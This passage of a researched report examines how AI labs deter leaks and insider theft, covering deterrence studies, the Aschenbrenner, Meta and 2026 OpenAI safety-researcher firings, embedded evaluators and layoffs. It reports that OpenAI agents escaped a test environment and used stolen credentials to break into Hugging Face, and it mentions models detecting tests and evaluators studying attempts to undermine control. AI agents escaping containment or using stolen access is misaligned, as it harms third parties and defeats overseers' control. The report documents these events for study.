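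The correlations also varied widely with culture and intent. The correlation for certainty was 0.56 in countries where people readily accept unequal power, such as China and South Korea, and 0.29 in countries where they don't, including the United States. Severity had a stronger association with malicious or partly malicious misuse (0.40) than with non-malicious misuse (0.24). This suggests that harsh penalties do more to discourage stealing files than leaving a workstation unlocked, but only one of the studies concerned clearly malicious acts. A well-meant leak to a newspaper doesn't fit neatly into either category.

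Most of this evidence is self-reported. About a third of the studies used invented scenarios. The others asked about people's own workplaces, but often about what they intended to do, and studies of past behaviour usually relied on people's own accounts. Trang and Brendel found no significant difference between the two approaches. That is only mildly reassuring, because both depend on employees telling researchers about breaking their employer's rules.

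The correlations could also arise partly because breaking the rules changes how likely people think punishment is. Someone who has shared confidential files for years without trouble has learned that the company rarely catches anyone, so they would report a low chance of punishment. Their answer would add to the correlation even if the threat of punishment had never influenced them.

The restaurant study in the previous section is better evidence because it measured theft itself. Theft fell even though managers fired few of the waiters the software flagged. This is good reason to think that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment, at least for petty theft. A lab would find it hard to make leakers feel as certain of being caught as the waiters did.

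Surveys may also underestimate how well dismissal from a lab deters leaks. *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, a study of future auditors, points out that the sanctions in this research are typically moderate, not career-ending, but an AI researcher with a reputation for leaking might never work at a frontier lab again.

### Excuses and duties

People who accept a rule may still break it if they can find a good enough excuse. Criminologists call this neutralisation, because the excuse cancels the guilt that would otherwise hold the person back. A leaker has plenty of excuses to choose from:

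| Excuse | What a leaker might think |
|---|---|
| Denial of injury | The product launches next week anyway, so nobody will be hurt. |
| Denial of responsibility | They never explained what was confidential. |
| The ledger | I've given this company three years of weekends and it owes me one. |
| Condemning the accusers | The executives talk to reporters all the time. |
| Necessity | I tried everything else first. |
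| Higher loyalty | I owe more to the public than to my employer. |

Siponen and Vance, in *Neutralization* (2010), gave employees short stories in which someone broke a security rule, and asked how likely they would be to do the same. Whether employees accepted excuses for breaking the rule, such as that it hurt nobody, predicted their answers better than the sanctions they expected. These answers were stated intentions, and people who already want to break a rule may adopt an excuse for it. Still, the result suggests a cheap way to discourage leaks. If staff think that leaks hurt nobody, the company can tell them about a colleague whose work a leak ruined.

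The last excuse in the table is harder to answer because the person may not see it as an excuse. Someone who believes that disclosure is a duty has no guilt to neutralise. They may think that staying silent is wrong and that doing right means losing their job. Punishment could even help them, because a warning gets more attention from a dismissed employee than from a current one. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue that security researchers should examine the assumptions behind deterrence theory before applying it to a new setting. One such assumption must be that the person wants to avoid the punishment more than they want to act.

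A strong sense of duty corresponds to a large b in the inequality. If an employee believes, as some at frontier labs do, that their company's work could kill everyone, few penalties an employer could impose would outweigh that sense of duty.

Most leakers probably have smaller reasons. *The Leaky Leviathan*, by the law professor David Pozen (2013), cites a list of motives for government leaks from Stephen Hess, who studied officials and the press. The list includes feeling important, pleasing a reporter, promoting or blocking a policy, settling a grudge, testing the public's reaction to an idea and exposing an abuse. Hess guessed that feeling important was the most common motive, while former officials more often mention policy. An employee who leaks to impress a reporter gains little and might stop after seeing a colleague fired.

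Firing leakers could therefore change the mix of leaks as well as their number. If it deters employees who leak gossip but not those who leak warnings, a larger share of the remaining leaks will concern safety or wrongdoing. The company may then conclude that its critics are its main leakers, when the firings have only deterred the other leakers.

### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Little is public about what Izmailov was accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people, told his side on a podcast. The blogger Zvi summarised his account that June in *OpenAI #8*.

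By Aschenbrenner's account, he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against foreign espionage were too weak. He sent it to the board after a serious security incident, and HR formally warned him for doing so. Before firing him, the company searched his communications and questioned him about his views on security and his team's loyalty. He also says someone told him the memo was why he was fired rather than just warned.

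By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI gave different reasons for firing him. Six months earlier, he had shared a document on safety ideas with researchers outside the company. He says he had removed the confidential parts, but OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) in 2027 or 2028. He replies that this timescale was already public. The company also said he had been unforthcoming because he could not remember whom he had sent the document to, and it objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders. OpenAI later told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

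Both accounts come from interested parties, and they only partly conflict. Aschenbrenner agrees that he sent the document to outsiders. OpenAI could have sincerely objected to that and still treated him more harshly because of the memo. Zvi concludes that, if Aschenbrenner's account is true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext, and notes that OpenAI had not responded in the week or so after the podcast. Companies often decline to discuss dismissals, so we can infer little from that silence.

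Staff who believed OpenAI's account of the dismissal learned that they could be fired for sharing a working document, even if they thought it harmless, while those who believed Aschenbrenner's learned to be careful about sending security complaints to the board. Neither group had much reason to conclude that the company could find an anonymous source, because Aschenbrenner had shared the document under his own name.

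The dismissal was also slow, coming six months after the sharing. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner shortly before he would have received equity worth nearly a million dollars, which shows that equity can make up much of S. He says the company offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, and he refused.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI the same month, also refused to sign. His exit papers would have barred him from criticising the company, and he understood that he would lose shares he had already earned if he didn't agree. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. The terms, meant to keep former employees quiet, led to a damaging story when the news outlet Vox published documents and emails about them. OpenAI then promised to change the terms.

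In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, while one who worked at Google DeepMind gave his name. Four people are too few to show much, but their choice fits a common problem with deterrence. People who are afraid may keep speaking but hide their identity, which lowers the chance of catching them.

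### Twenty dismissals at Meta

In January 2025, after a rise in press reports about internal meetings, Meta warned staff in a memo that it would fire leakers, according to Quartz. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also complained about leaks, according to TechSpot. On 8 February, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the company was close to identifying those responsible, according to TheCable. By the end of the month Meta had dismissed about 20 people. It said that leaking is against the rules "no matter the intent" and that it expected more dismissals (Roush, 2025, *Facebook parent fires 20 for leaking information*).

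Meta's approach was a better-designed deterrent than the Aschenbrenner case. Meta stated the rule, warned staff that it could catch leakers, and caught some within weeks. Its public statement didn't say who had leaked what, so outsiders cannot judge whether it found the right people. The statement also treated motive as irrelevant, which makes the rule easier to enforce but treats an employee who reveals a danger the same as one who reveals a product.

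The memo and Bosworth's remarks were meant for employees, but both became public, so somebody was presumably still leaking while the company warned people not to.

### Did leaks fall afterwards?

Nobody seems to have published a count of leaks at either company before and after the dismissals. Leaks continued at OpenAI. Almost two years after it fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, an unnamed source told a reporter about the company's tool for catching people who talk to reporters. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more researchers over their handling of sensitive information, which they dispute. But deterrence can be worthwhile without stopping every leak, and there might have been more leaks without the dismissals.

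Even a careful count of leaks before and after a firing would prove little, because companies tend to crack down after unusually bad periods, which tend to be followed by ordinary ones whatever anyone does. If a company averages eight leaks a quarter and the number varies by chance, about one quarter in nine will have 12 or more. If the company fires someone after a quarter with 12, it can expect eight in the next, a fall of a third, even if the firing has no effect.

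Leaks may fall after a firing for reasons other than deterrence. A lab that fires leakers often restricts access to documents in the same month, and the press may lose interest in the company. Firing leakers may also reduce leaks just by removing them. If 20 people produced most of Meta's leaks, firing them would have stopped most of the leaks even if it deterred no one else.

Counting leaks in the press measures the wrong thing. The count leaves out training methods passed to rivals, and a drop can look like success when employees are too scared to give safety warnings. A lab also can't easily find a comparison group like the one the restaurant researchers used, because the whole company quickly hears about a dismissal.

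### Would trust work better?

A lab that can't rely on fear to keep its secrets might hope to rely on trust. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, made a version of this argument against the June 2024 letter. As Zvi quotes him, staff had long been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public, with support from the labs' leaders, on the one condition that they didn't disclose confidential information. He thought the letter threatened this arrangement by asking companies not to punish some disclosures of confidential material, which could itself be dangerous. The signatories did accept that employees should first use an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, once such a process existed.

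Achiam was describing an informal sanction, the loss of colleagues' trust. Trang and Brendel's results give the argument some support, because informal sanctions had correlations about as large as formal ones, although only four studies measured informal sanctions.

Anthropic has a reputation for being more cautious than its rivals, and many of its staff joined because they share its aims. But in June 2026 internal messages still reached The New York Times. The Trump administration, citing security concerns, had just forced the company to disable a new model (PBS News Hour, *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive*, 2026). In a crisis like that, more reporters call and a single message is worth more to them, so b rises for every employee.

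The leak shows that shared aims don't guarantee secrecy, but it is very weak evidence that they don't help. If each of a lab's 5,000 employees had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking to the press in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. A culture that halved every employee's risk would only lower that to about 92%. We should therefore expect leaks from a large company even if its culture is excellent. To tell whether culture helps, we would need to compare the number of leaks at companies with good and bad cultures.

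It is also unclear who passed on the messages or why. An angry employee could have done it, but so could a loyal one who thought the public would side with Anthropic after seeing them. Someone outside the company might also have taken them. Cathedral showed this was possible when it reached Anthropic's Slack messages. A culture of trust would probably help prevent leaks by angry employees, but it might encourage leaks by loyal ones and wouldn't affect outsiders.

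### People who have already left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and announced it in a public post, writing that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views when Mills (2026) interviewed him for *Scoop*. He had worked at the company for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

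The threat of dismissal doesn't deter someone who is already resigning. Coxon had also given up the money that might have kept him quiet, and told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which presumably made it easier to give up his Anthropic shares. A sceptic could point out that the OpenAI shares also gave him a stake in a competitor.

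Nobody has shown that he leaked any secrets. He gave his opinion of the risks and described in general terms what it is like to work with models that can detect when someone is testing them. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but was worried about what competition might lead it to do later. A company might dislike such a warning more than a leaked product plan, but the warning doesn't help anyone copy a model.

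His case shows that an employer has the most influence shortly before an employee's shares vest. Shares that will vest in two months are a strong reason to stay quiet, but once they have vested, the employee can sell them and leave. OpenAI tried to extend this influence with its old exit terms, which put vested shares at risk. That threat raises S for people who leave, but it applies to criticism as well as secrets. Kokotajlo's refusal suggests that it fails with the people who feel most strongly, and it probably works best on those with little to say.

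A lab can still threaten to sue a former employee who reveals trade secrets. This threat is more precise than dismissal because the company has to show a court that the information was secret.

### Do companies tolerate leaks that help them?

The US government threatens leakers with prison but rarely prosecutes them. By 2013, when Pozen wrote, it had brought about a dozen cases over leaks to the press in the 96 years since the Espionage Act, eight of them under President Obama. Even among leaks that agencies had reported to the Justice Department or officials had otherwise documented, fewer than 0.3% led to an indictment. If p were 0.003, S would have to exceed 3,333 to deter the tempted employee in the first section, which is more than 33 times the value of S used there.

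Pozen, who interviewed about two dozen current and former officials, thinks the usual explanation for why the government rarely punishes leakers, that they are hard to catch and a trial would reveal more secrets, is only partly right. Most agencies outside the intelligence services rarely report leaks. Administrative penalties are much easier to impose than criminal ones, yet the State Department, the Treasury and two other agencies found no records of using them against people suspected of leaking to the press. Presidents have also left in place obstacles they could have tried to remove, such as the strict limits on demanding journalists' records.

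Pozen's explanation is that governments gain from leaks. White House staff often "plant" secret information by giving it to reporters anonymously, with approval. Officials could describe drone strikes in Yemen this way, for example, without formally admitting to a secret programme or embarrassing the Yemeni government. Planting works only if readers can't be sure that a story was planted. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, people would work out that the unpunished ones were authorised. Many disclosures fall between plants and unauthorised leaks, and Pozen calls these "pleaks".

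In *Creaky Leviathan*, Sagar (2013) doubts that officials tolerate harmful leaks because they provide cover for planted stories. Experienced observers can often guess who planted a story by asking whom it helps, so unauthorised leaks don't provide much cover. He thinks governments mostly lack the power to stop leaks. If prosecutors routinely demanded reporters' records, leakers would go to foreign publishers, and the press and campaigners punish politicians who pursue leakers too hard. Sagar seems more persuasive about large unauthorised leaks such as Edward Snowden's, because it is hard to believe anyone in power wanted them. Pozen better explains why agencies ignore so many small ones.

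Leaks from the US government continued after the Obama administration prosecuted more leakers than all its predecessors combined. ACS (2017), a paper from a US legal organisation, quotes the Trump administration complaining of a "staggering number of leaks". But about eight prosecutions hardly changed an individual official's chance of being punished, so this is weak evidence about what a high chance of punishment would do.

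Pozen suggests that some of his arguments may apply to other institutions. AI companies have similar reasons to plant stories. An anonymous report about an upcoming model can unsettle a competitor, and one about a funding round can attract investors, without committing the company to anything. If companies also tolerated real leaks to disguise the planted stories, they would rarely punish leakers.

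Meta doesn't fit this prediction. It fired more people in one investigation than the US government had prosecuted for leaking to the press in almost a century. Firing someone is far easier than prosecuting them, but the government also made little use of its easier penalties. A company can fire an employee without a jury, and it needs ambiguity less because it can usually publish what it wants people to know. OpenAI's firings and its reported leak-tracing tool also suggest that it wants to catch leakers.

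Companies may still tolerate leaks that flatter them or come from senior people. Testing this would require collecting a company's leaks, sorting them by whom they helped, and finding out which ones the company investigated, which only the company knows. The recruiter's remark that AI executives do what they like is one reason to suspect that the rules apply more strictly to junior staff.

The threat of dismissal weakens if staff come to suspect that the company objects to criticism rather than to leaks. An engineer will find this easy to believe after reading an admiring article full of details that only executives knew, then seeing a colleague fired over a less flattering one. A lab that wants its engineers to take the rule seriously should investigate the leaks behind admiring articles too.

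## What happened when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026?

By the start of October 2026, OpenAI had recently fired three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they had been doing their jobs. Staff had to decide whether the company had fired them for being careless with secrets or for criticizing it.

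### From the Hugging Face intrusion to the dismissals

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents wanted information they needed for a task, Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal records, and a detailed report came out in late August. The investigators called their work "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), but the report showed the public how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved.

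Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager who co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". About two weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days later, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

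The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Its sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI staff had found the recorder in the Alfozan case that same week, but nothing public links the two. On 8 October, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI replied on X the next morning.

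### The allegations and the answers

OpenAI has not publicly attributed a specific act to any of the three. Most of what outsiders know about the individual allegations therefore comes from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who deny them in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X.

| Subject | Allegation, and who reports it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
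| Balesni's work with other companies | Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property | Board members and executives knew about the work; he removed sensitive details and never shared intellectual property |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | Wang says OpenAI gave this as its reason | She had the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened a sensitive email by accident |
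| A leak to The Information | The letter responds to versions of events circulating at OpenAI | None of the three was the source, and they don't know who was |

Korbak had permission to talk to METR, but it may not have covered everything he knew. He could have been allowed to explain what an agent did at Hugging Face, an obvious part of the job, without being allowed to describe OpenAI's plans for its next model. Korbak says nobody told him which statements were the problem or put anything in writing. METR declined to comment on the firings.

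Balesni was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can sometimes catch a plan to deceive someone. Companies can hardly negotiate limits on designs that hide this reasoning without discussing those designs, which are among the things rivals most want to know. Balesni says he checked in with his managers and took out sensitive details before sharing anything. Leopold Aschenbrenner said much the same about the document OpenAI cited when it fired him in 2024. An employee and a company can sincerely disagree about which details are sensitive, so written approval of the exact text would protect both.

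Wang's account should be the easiest to check. According to the letter, her messages and the executive's appeared in a single inbox with nothing to tell them apart, and when she opened one of the executive's by mistake, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. If so, there should be dated records of two IT requests and a message to the executive. The access log alone would look the same if she had been snooping. If the other records support her and OpenAI had no further complaint, it fired her for an accident that its own IT department had made possible. But OpenAI might know of other emails that she hasn't mentioned.

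The leak concerned a 1 September article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The three say they had no reason to leak, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This supports their denial only modestly, because someone worried about unreadable models might also hope that publicity would put pressure on OpenAI. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and the other reports of OpenAI's statements do not quote the company accusing them of this leak. The letter also mentions a rumour about a board-level memo, which the three say OpenAI never raised with them.

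### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust.

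OpenAI gave reporters a little more detail. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Forlini about a "pattern of misconduct" and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. If OpenAI is right, the researchers' accounts leave out something important. But its wording is loose enough to cover three people who each broke one rule, and colleagues would judge that very differently from one person who ignored repeated warnings.

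OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. The company says it circulated the memo on 7 October, before the three went public.

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep such details from the public. They may want to protect a former employee's privacy or prepare for a lawsuit, and describing a leaked secret could leak it again. None of these reasons would justify keeping the details from the accused, which the dismissed researchers say OpenAI did. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. If that is the whole story, Korbak had no chance to answer a specific accusation, and the process was poor even if the decision was correct.

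### Where is the line?

The letter's main argument is about the people who still work at OpenAI. The three researchers say they followed the working norms of the time. They argue that if OpenAI can suddenly fire people for conduct it considered normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is", and safety staff will avoid anything that might cross it, including conversations with outside experts that OpenAI wants them to have.

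OpenAI's answer that the policies were clear may be true and still not address this argument, because managers can allow every day what a written policy clearly forbids. Employees then learn the real rule from what happens around them, and they learn from a dismissal that it has changed. A change like this embittered some of the saboteurs whom Band and colleagues studied.

According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on, because nobody had done anything like it before. This could also fit OpenAI's account, since a general ban on sharing unreleased research might have been clear even while the instructions for dealing with METR changed from week to week. Finding out would require comparing each disclosure with the policies in force on the day it was made.

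The argument about uncertainty holds whether or not the three were innocent. If one of them had, say, sent a rival the design of an unreleased model, colleagues who knew this would have no reason to worry about an ordinary call to METR. But colleagues who knew only that someone close to METR had lost their job might stop calling.

Under the inequality from the first section, a small rise in the perceived risk of dismissal could be enough to deter a safety warning. Suppose an engineer has found something METR ought to know, and values telling METR at 2 and keeping the job at 100. If the engineer sees a 1% chance of dismissal, the expected loss is 1, so the engineer tells METR. At 3%, the expected loss is 3, and the engineer stays quiet. The same rise wouldn't stop the tempted employee, who valued breaking the rules at 10. Most of the benefit of a safety warning goes to other people, so an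 unexplained dismissal can discourage warnings well before it discourages theft.

Without discussing the three dismissed researchers, OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by setting out how employees may work with external safety organisations, as the letter requests. The rules could list what staff may discuss, who approves exceptions and what happens to someone who reports their own mistake.

### Reactions outside the company

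Critics quickly described the three as whistleblowers. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) appeared on the day the news broke and quoted a campaigner who accused Altman of firing "the very people hired to keep us safe". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that by the end of the month, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until there was independent oversight.

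The label "whistleblower" doesn't fit the researchers' own accounts very well. Korbak and Balesni describe authorised work with outsiders, and Wang describes an accident. None of them says that OpenAI's stated reason was a report of wrongdoing. They do believe the stated reasons were pretexts, and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. If he is right, the dismissals would discourage whistleblowers even if none of the three was one.

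Koch and his co-authors, some of whom help AI whistleblowers, think OpenAI contradicted itself by promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for doing so. The two are compatible if the company wants to choose what it shares, but the critics object to that too. They point out that OpenAI kept quiet about at least one other incident involving its agents for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Nolan (2026) similarly concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Evaluators who hear only from approved people on approved subjects may miss important incidents.

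### Did outside evaluators lose access?

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. But on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed METR as one of four organisations whose staff would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
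|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
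| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had, including the raw reasoning of at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It also says this access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, which Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also wrote about Aschenbrenner, welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but considers the promise unmet. He adds that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

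The limits on talking to staff are the most relevant to the letter. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

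OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. The limits can also be defended on security grounds, because embedded assessors are themselves insiders and Slack access would let them read a great deal unrelated to their task. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have offered more without the dispute with the three researchers.

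These terms partly meet the letter's request for clarity. An employee who wants to talk to Apollo can now find out whether they have approval instead of guessing. But employees who want to warn Apollo without their employer knowing, who may have the most to tell, have no obvious way to do so.

Under the agreements, Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, one of the letter's recipients. Transluce will also give the committee its complete findings. The public version will leave out results about internal-only models, so the committee will sometimes know about problems that nobody else outside management does.

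### How would we know whether staff have gone quiet?

The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI fired the three. The timing counts a little in the company's favour, because firing safety researchers days after promising more openness was bound to look terrible, so managers presumably thought they had a serious reason. The missing details count against the company, as does the odd mixture of reasons the three report, since opening an executive's email and talking to METR don't obviously belong to one pattern. A better test would be whether OpenAI fired other employees for similar conduct, such as telling a supplier too much or keeping access to a manager's inbox. If it usually gave a warning, firing these three would need more explanation.

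So far, the main evidence that the dismissals had a chilling effect is what the three researchers say about their former colleagues. They may hear things from friends at the company, but they also have a stake in whether people believe there was one. OpenAI says it welcomes concerns, but that isn't a measure of the effect either.

The company could count the concerns staff raise through its reporting channels before and after October, but a fall might mean either that people were scared or that less was going wrong. The share of anonymous reports would be more informative, because better safety would not easily explain a switch from signed to anonymous warnings. Contact with evaluators is harder to interpret, since the new approval rules would reduce informal conversations even if nobody was afraid.

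Departures are public more often, but small counts are hard to interpret. In a safety group of 100 people where ten leave in a typical year, we would expect two or three departures a quarter, but five or more would occur by chance about once every nine quarters. People also leave for better pay. A more direct method is to survey staff on whether they would tell an evaluator about a serious problem. The survey would need earlier answers for comparison, and an outside body should run it, because people who fear their employer may not answer its questions honestly.

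The one rough public baseline is a petition for slowing down the development of the most advanced AI, which 394 OpenAI employees signed after the Hugging Face attack, according to Korbak and colleagues. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, fear might be one reason, though some employees might have changed their minds.

The assessors may provide better evidence. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, and Apollo may also reveal when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said. If Apollo reported how many approved employees agreed to talk and how many others tried to talk, outsiders would have their first independent sign of how freely OpenAI's staff speak.

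## What do mass layoffs do to a company's secrets?

Companies usually lay people off to save money or change direction, not to protect secrets. *The Timing of Mass Layoff Episodes* (Weingarden, 2017) matched the financial reports of listed US companies with the layoffs they announced between 2007 and 2012, and found that layoffs respond to accumulated changes in a company's finances. Any effect on security is therefore mostly incidental, and could be good or bad.

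A smaller workforce might be safer because fewer people can reach the secrets. Suppose again that one in every 1,000 of a lab's 5,000 employees will steal something important, for a total of five thefts. If the lab lays off 10% of its staff without knowing who the thieves are, it can expect 4.5 thefts. But this reduction disappears if the 4,500 who stay become slightly more likely to steal, at one in 900 instead of one in 1,000. It also depends on the 500 who leave taking nothing with them. The lab could get the same reduction by withdrawing access from 500 people who don't need it, without losing their work.

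The case against layoffs is that they create more departing employees and more grievances. They can also leave fewer people to defend the company. ITPro Today's *Tech Layoffs and Cybersecurity* warns that cuts to security teams overburden those who remain.

Layoffs also weaken deterrence. In the first section's inequality, the tempted employee obeyed the rules under closer monitoring because the expected penalty, p × S, was 15 and the benefit of breaking them, b, was only 10. If that employee expects to lose the job anyway, S might fall from 100 to 60. Then p × S is 9, which is less than b, so the employee breaks the rules even without feeling any resentment.

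### A pay cut at two factories

Some of the best evidence on grievance comes from a company that cut pay to avoid layoffs. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied three of its factories in the American Midwest, which made small mechanical parts. After losing two large contracts, the company cut everyone's pay at two of the factories by 15% for ten weeks. Greenberg used the third for comparison because it didn't depend on those contracts and kept its normal pay.

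Greenberg chose at random how each of the two factories would be told about the cut. At one, the company's president held a 90-minute meeting, said how much he regretted the cut, showed charts of the company's cash flow, and explained that the cut would prevent layoffs and apply to everyone, including him. He spent about an hour on questions. At the other, a vice-president took 15 minutes, blamed the lost contracts, didn't apologise, and offered to answer "one or two questions" before catching a plane.

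Each week, headquarters staff who didn't know what Greenberg was testing checked how much of the factories' tools and supplies had gone missing without explanation.

| Factory | Stock missing during the ten weeks | Staff who resigned during them |
|---|---|---|
| No pay cut | 3.7% | 0 of 65 |
| Pay cut, full explanation | 5.7% | 1 of 63 |
| Pay cut, curt explanation | 8.9% | 12 of 52 |

The three factories had similar theft rates before and after the cut. During the cut, the factory given the curt explanation lost 5.2 percentage points more stock than the comparison factory, and the one given the full explanation lost 2.0 points more. The longer, kinder meeting therefore seems to have prevented about three-fifths of the extra theft.

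Each group had only one factory, so something else about the factories could explain part of the difference. The better meeting also had more information, more sympathy and a more senior speaker, so we can't tell which of these mattered. *Correlates of Employee Theft* surveyed staff at 18 fast-food restaurants and found that procedural justice helped explain how much theft they saw around them, while job satisfaction and how respectfully managers treated people did not. This suggests that a polite manner can't make up for an unfair decision, but a survey of what staff noticed is weaker evidence than a weekly stock count.

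An AI lab would struggle to copy the president's speech. He could truthfully say that the sacrifice was temporary, that everyone shared it and that it would save jobs, but a manager can't say any of this to someone being laid off. Greenberg thought that an explanation has to seem honest to work. Meta earned more than $26 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and then laid off about 8,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Such a company can explain that it would rather spend the money on data centres, but it can't credibly claim to be short of money.

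The factory workers took tools and supplies, not secrets worth millions, so the study is most relevant to a lab's smaller problems, such as an annoyed engineer who keeps a copy of some code or forwards a memo to a reporter.

### The people who leave next

Layoffs also make other people resign. Trevor and Nyberg (2008) studied this across several industries in *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs*. According to *Layoffs That Don't Break Your Company*, they found that cutting 1% of a workforce leads to a 31% rise in voluntary departures the next year.

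The 31% is a relative rise. If a lab of 5,000 people normally loses 10% of them a year, 500 resign. If it lays off 50 people, or 1% of its staff, the same rise would mean 655 resignations, about three extra for each person laid off. We shouldn't scale this up to larger layoffs, since that would imply that a 10% cut quadruples resignations. People also leave struggling companies whether or not there are layoffs, which may account for part of the rise.

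Still, even a much smaller effect would matter to a lab. A lab that lays off recruiters and marketers and spares everyone who knows how it trains its models can't control who resigns afterwards. Those who find new jobs most easily are presumably the researchers its rivals want.

### The last weeks in the job

Employees who steal secrets often do so around the time they resign. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analysed 48 thefts that US prosecutors had taken to court. In 56% of them, the insider stole something within a month of resigning. Most took material from their own area of work, and almost half had helped to create what they took. Many seem to have felt that the material belonged to them, including some who had signed agreements stating that it did not.

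Only 23% showed signs of dissatisfaction with the job, which fits the earlier finding that theft depends less on resentment than sabotage does. The threat of layoffs was one source of dissatisfaction, but it could also encourage theft by employees who bear the company no ill will. Of the 27 insiders who acted mainly alone, more than a third had no particular plan for the information and took it in case they ever needed it. An engineer who hears that layoffs are coming might copy two years of work for the same reason.

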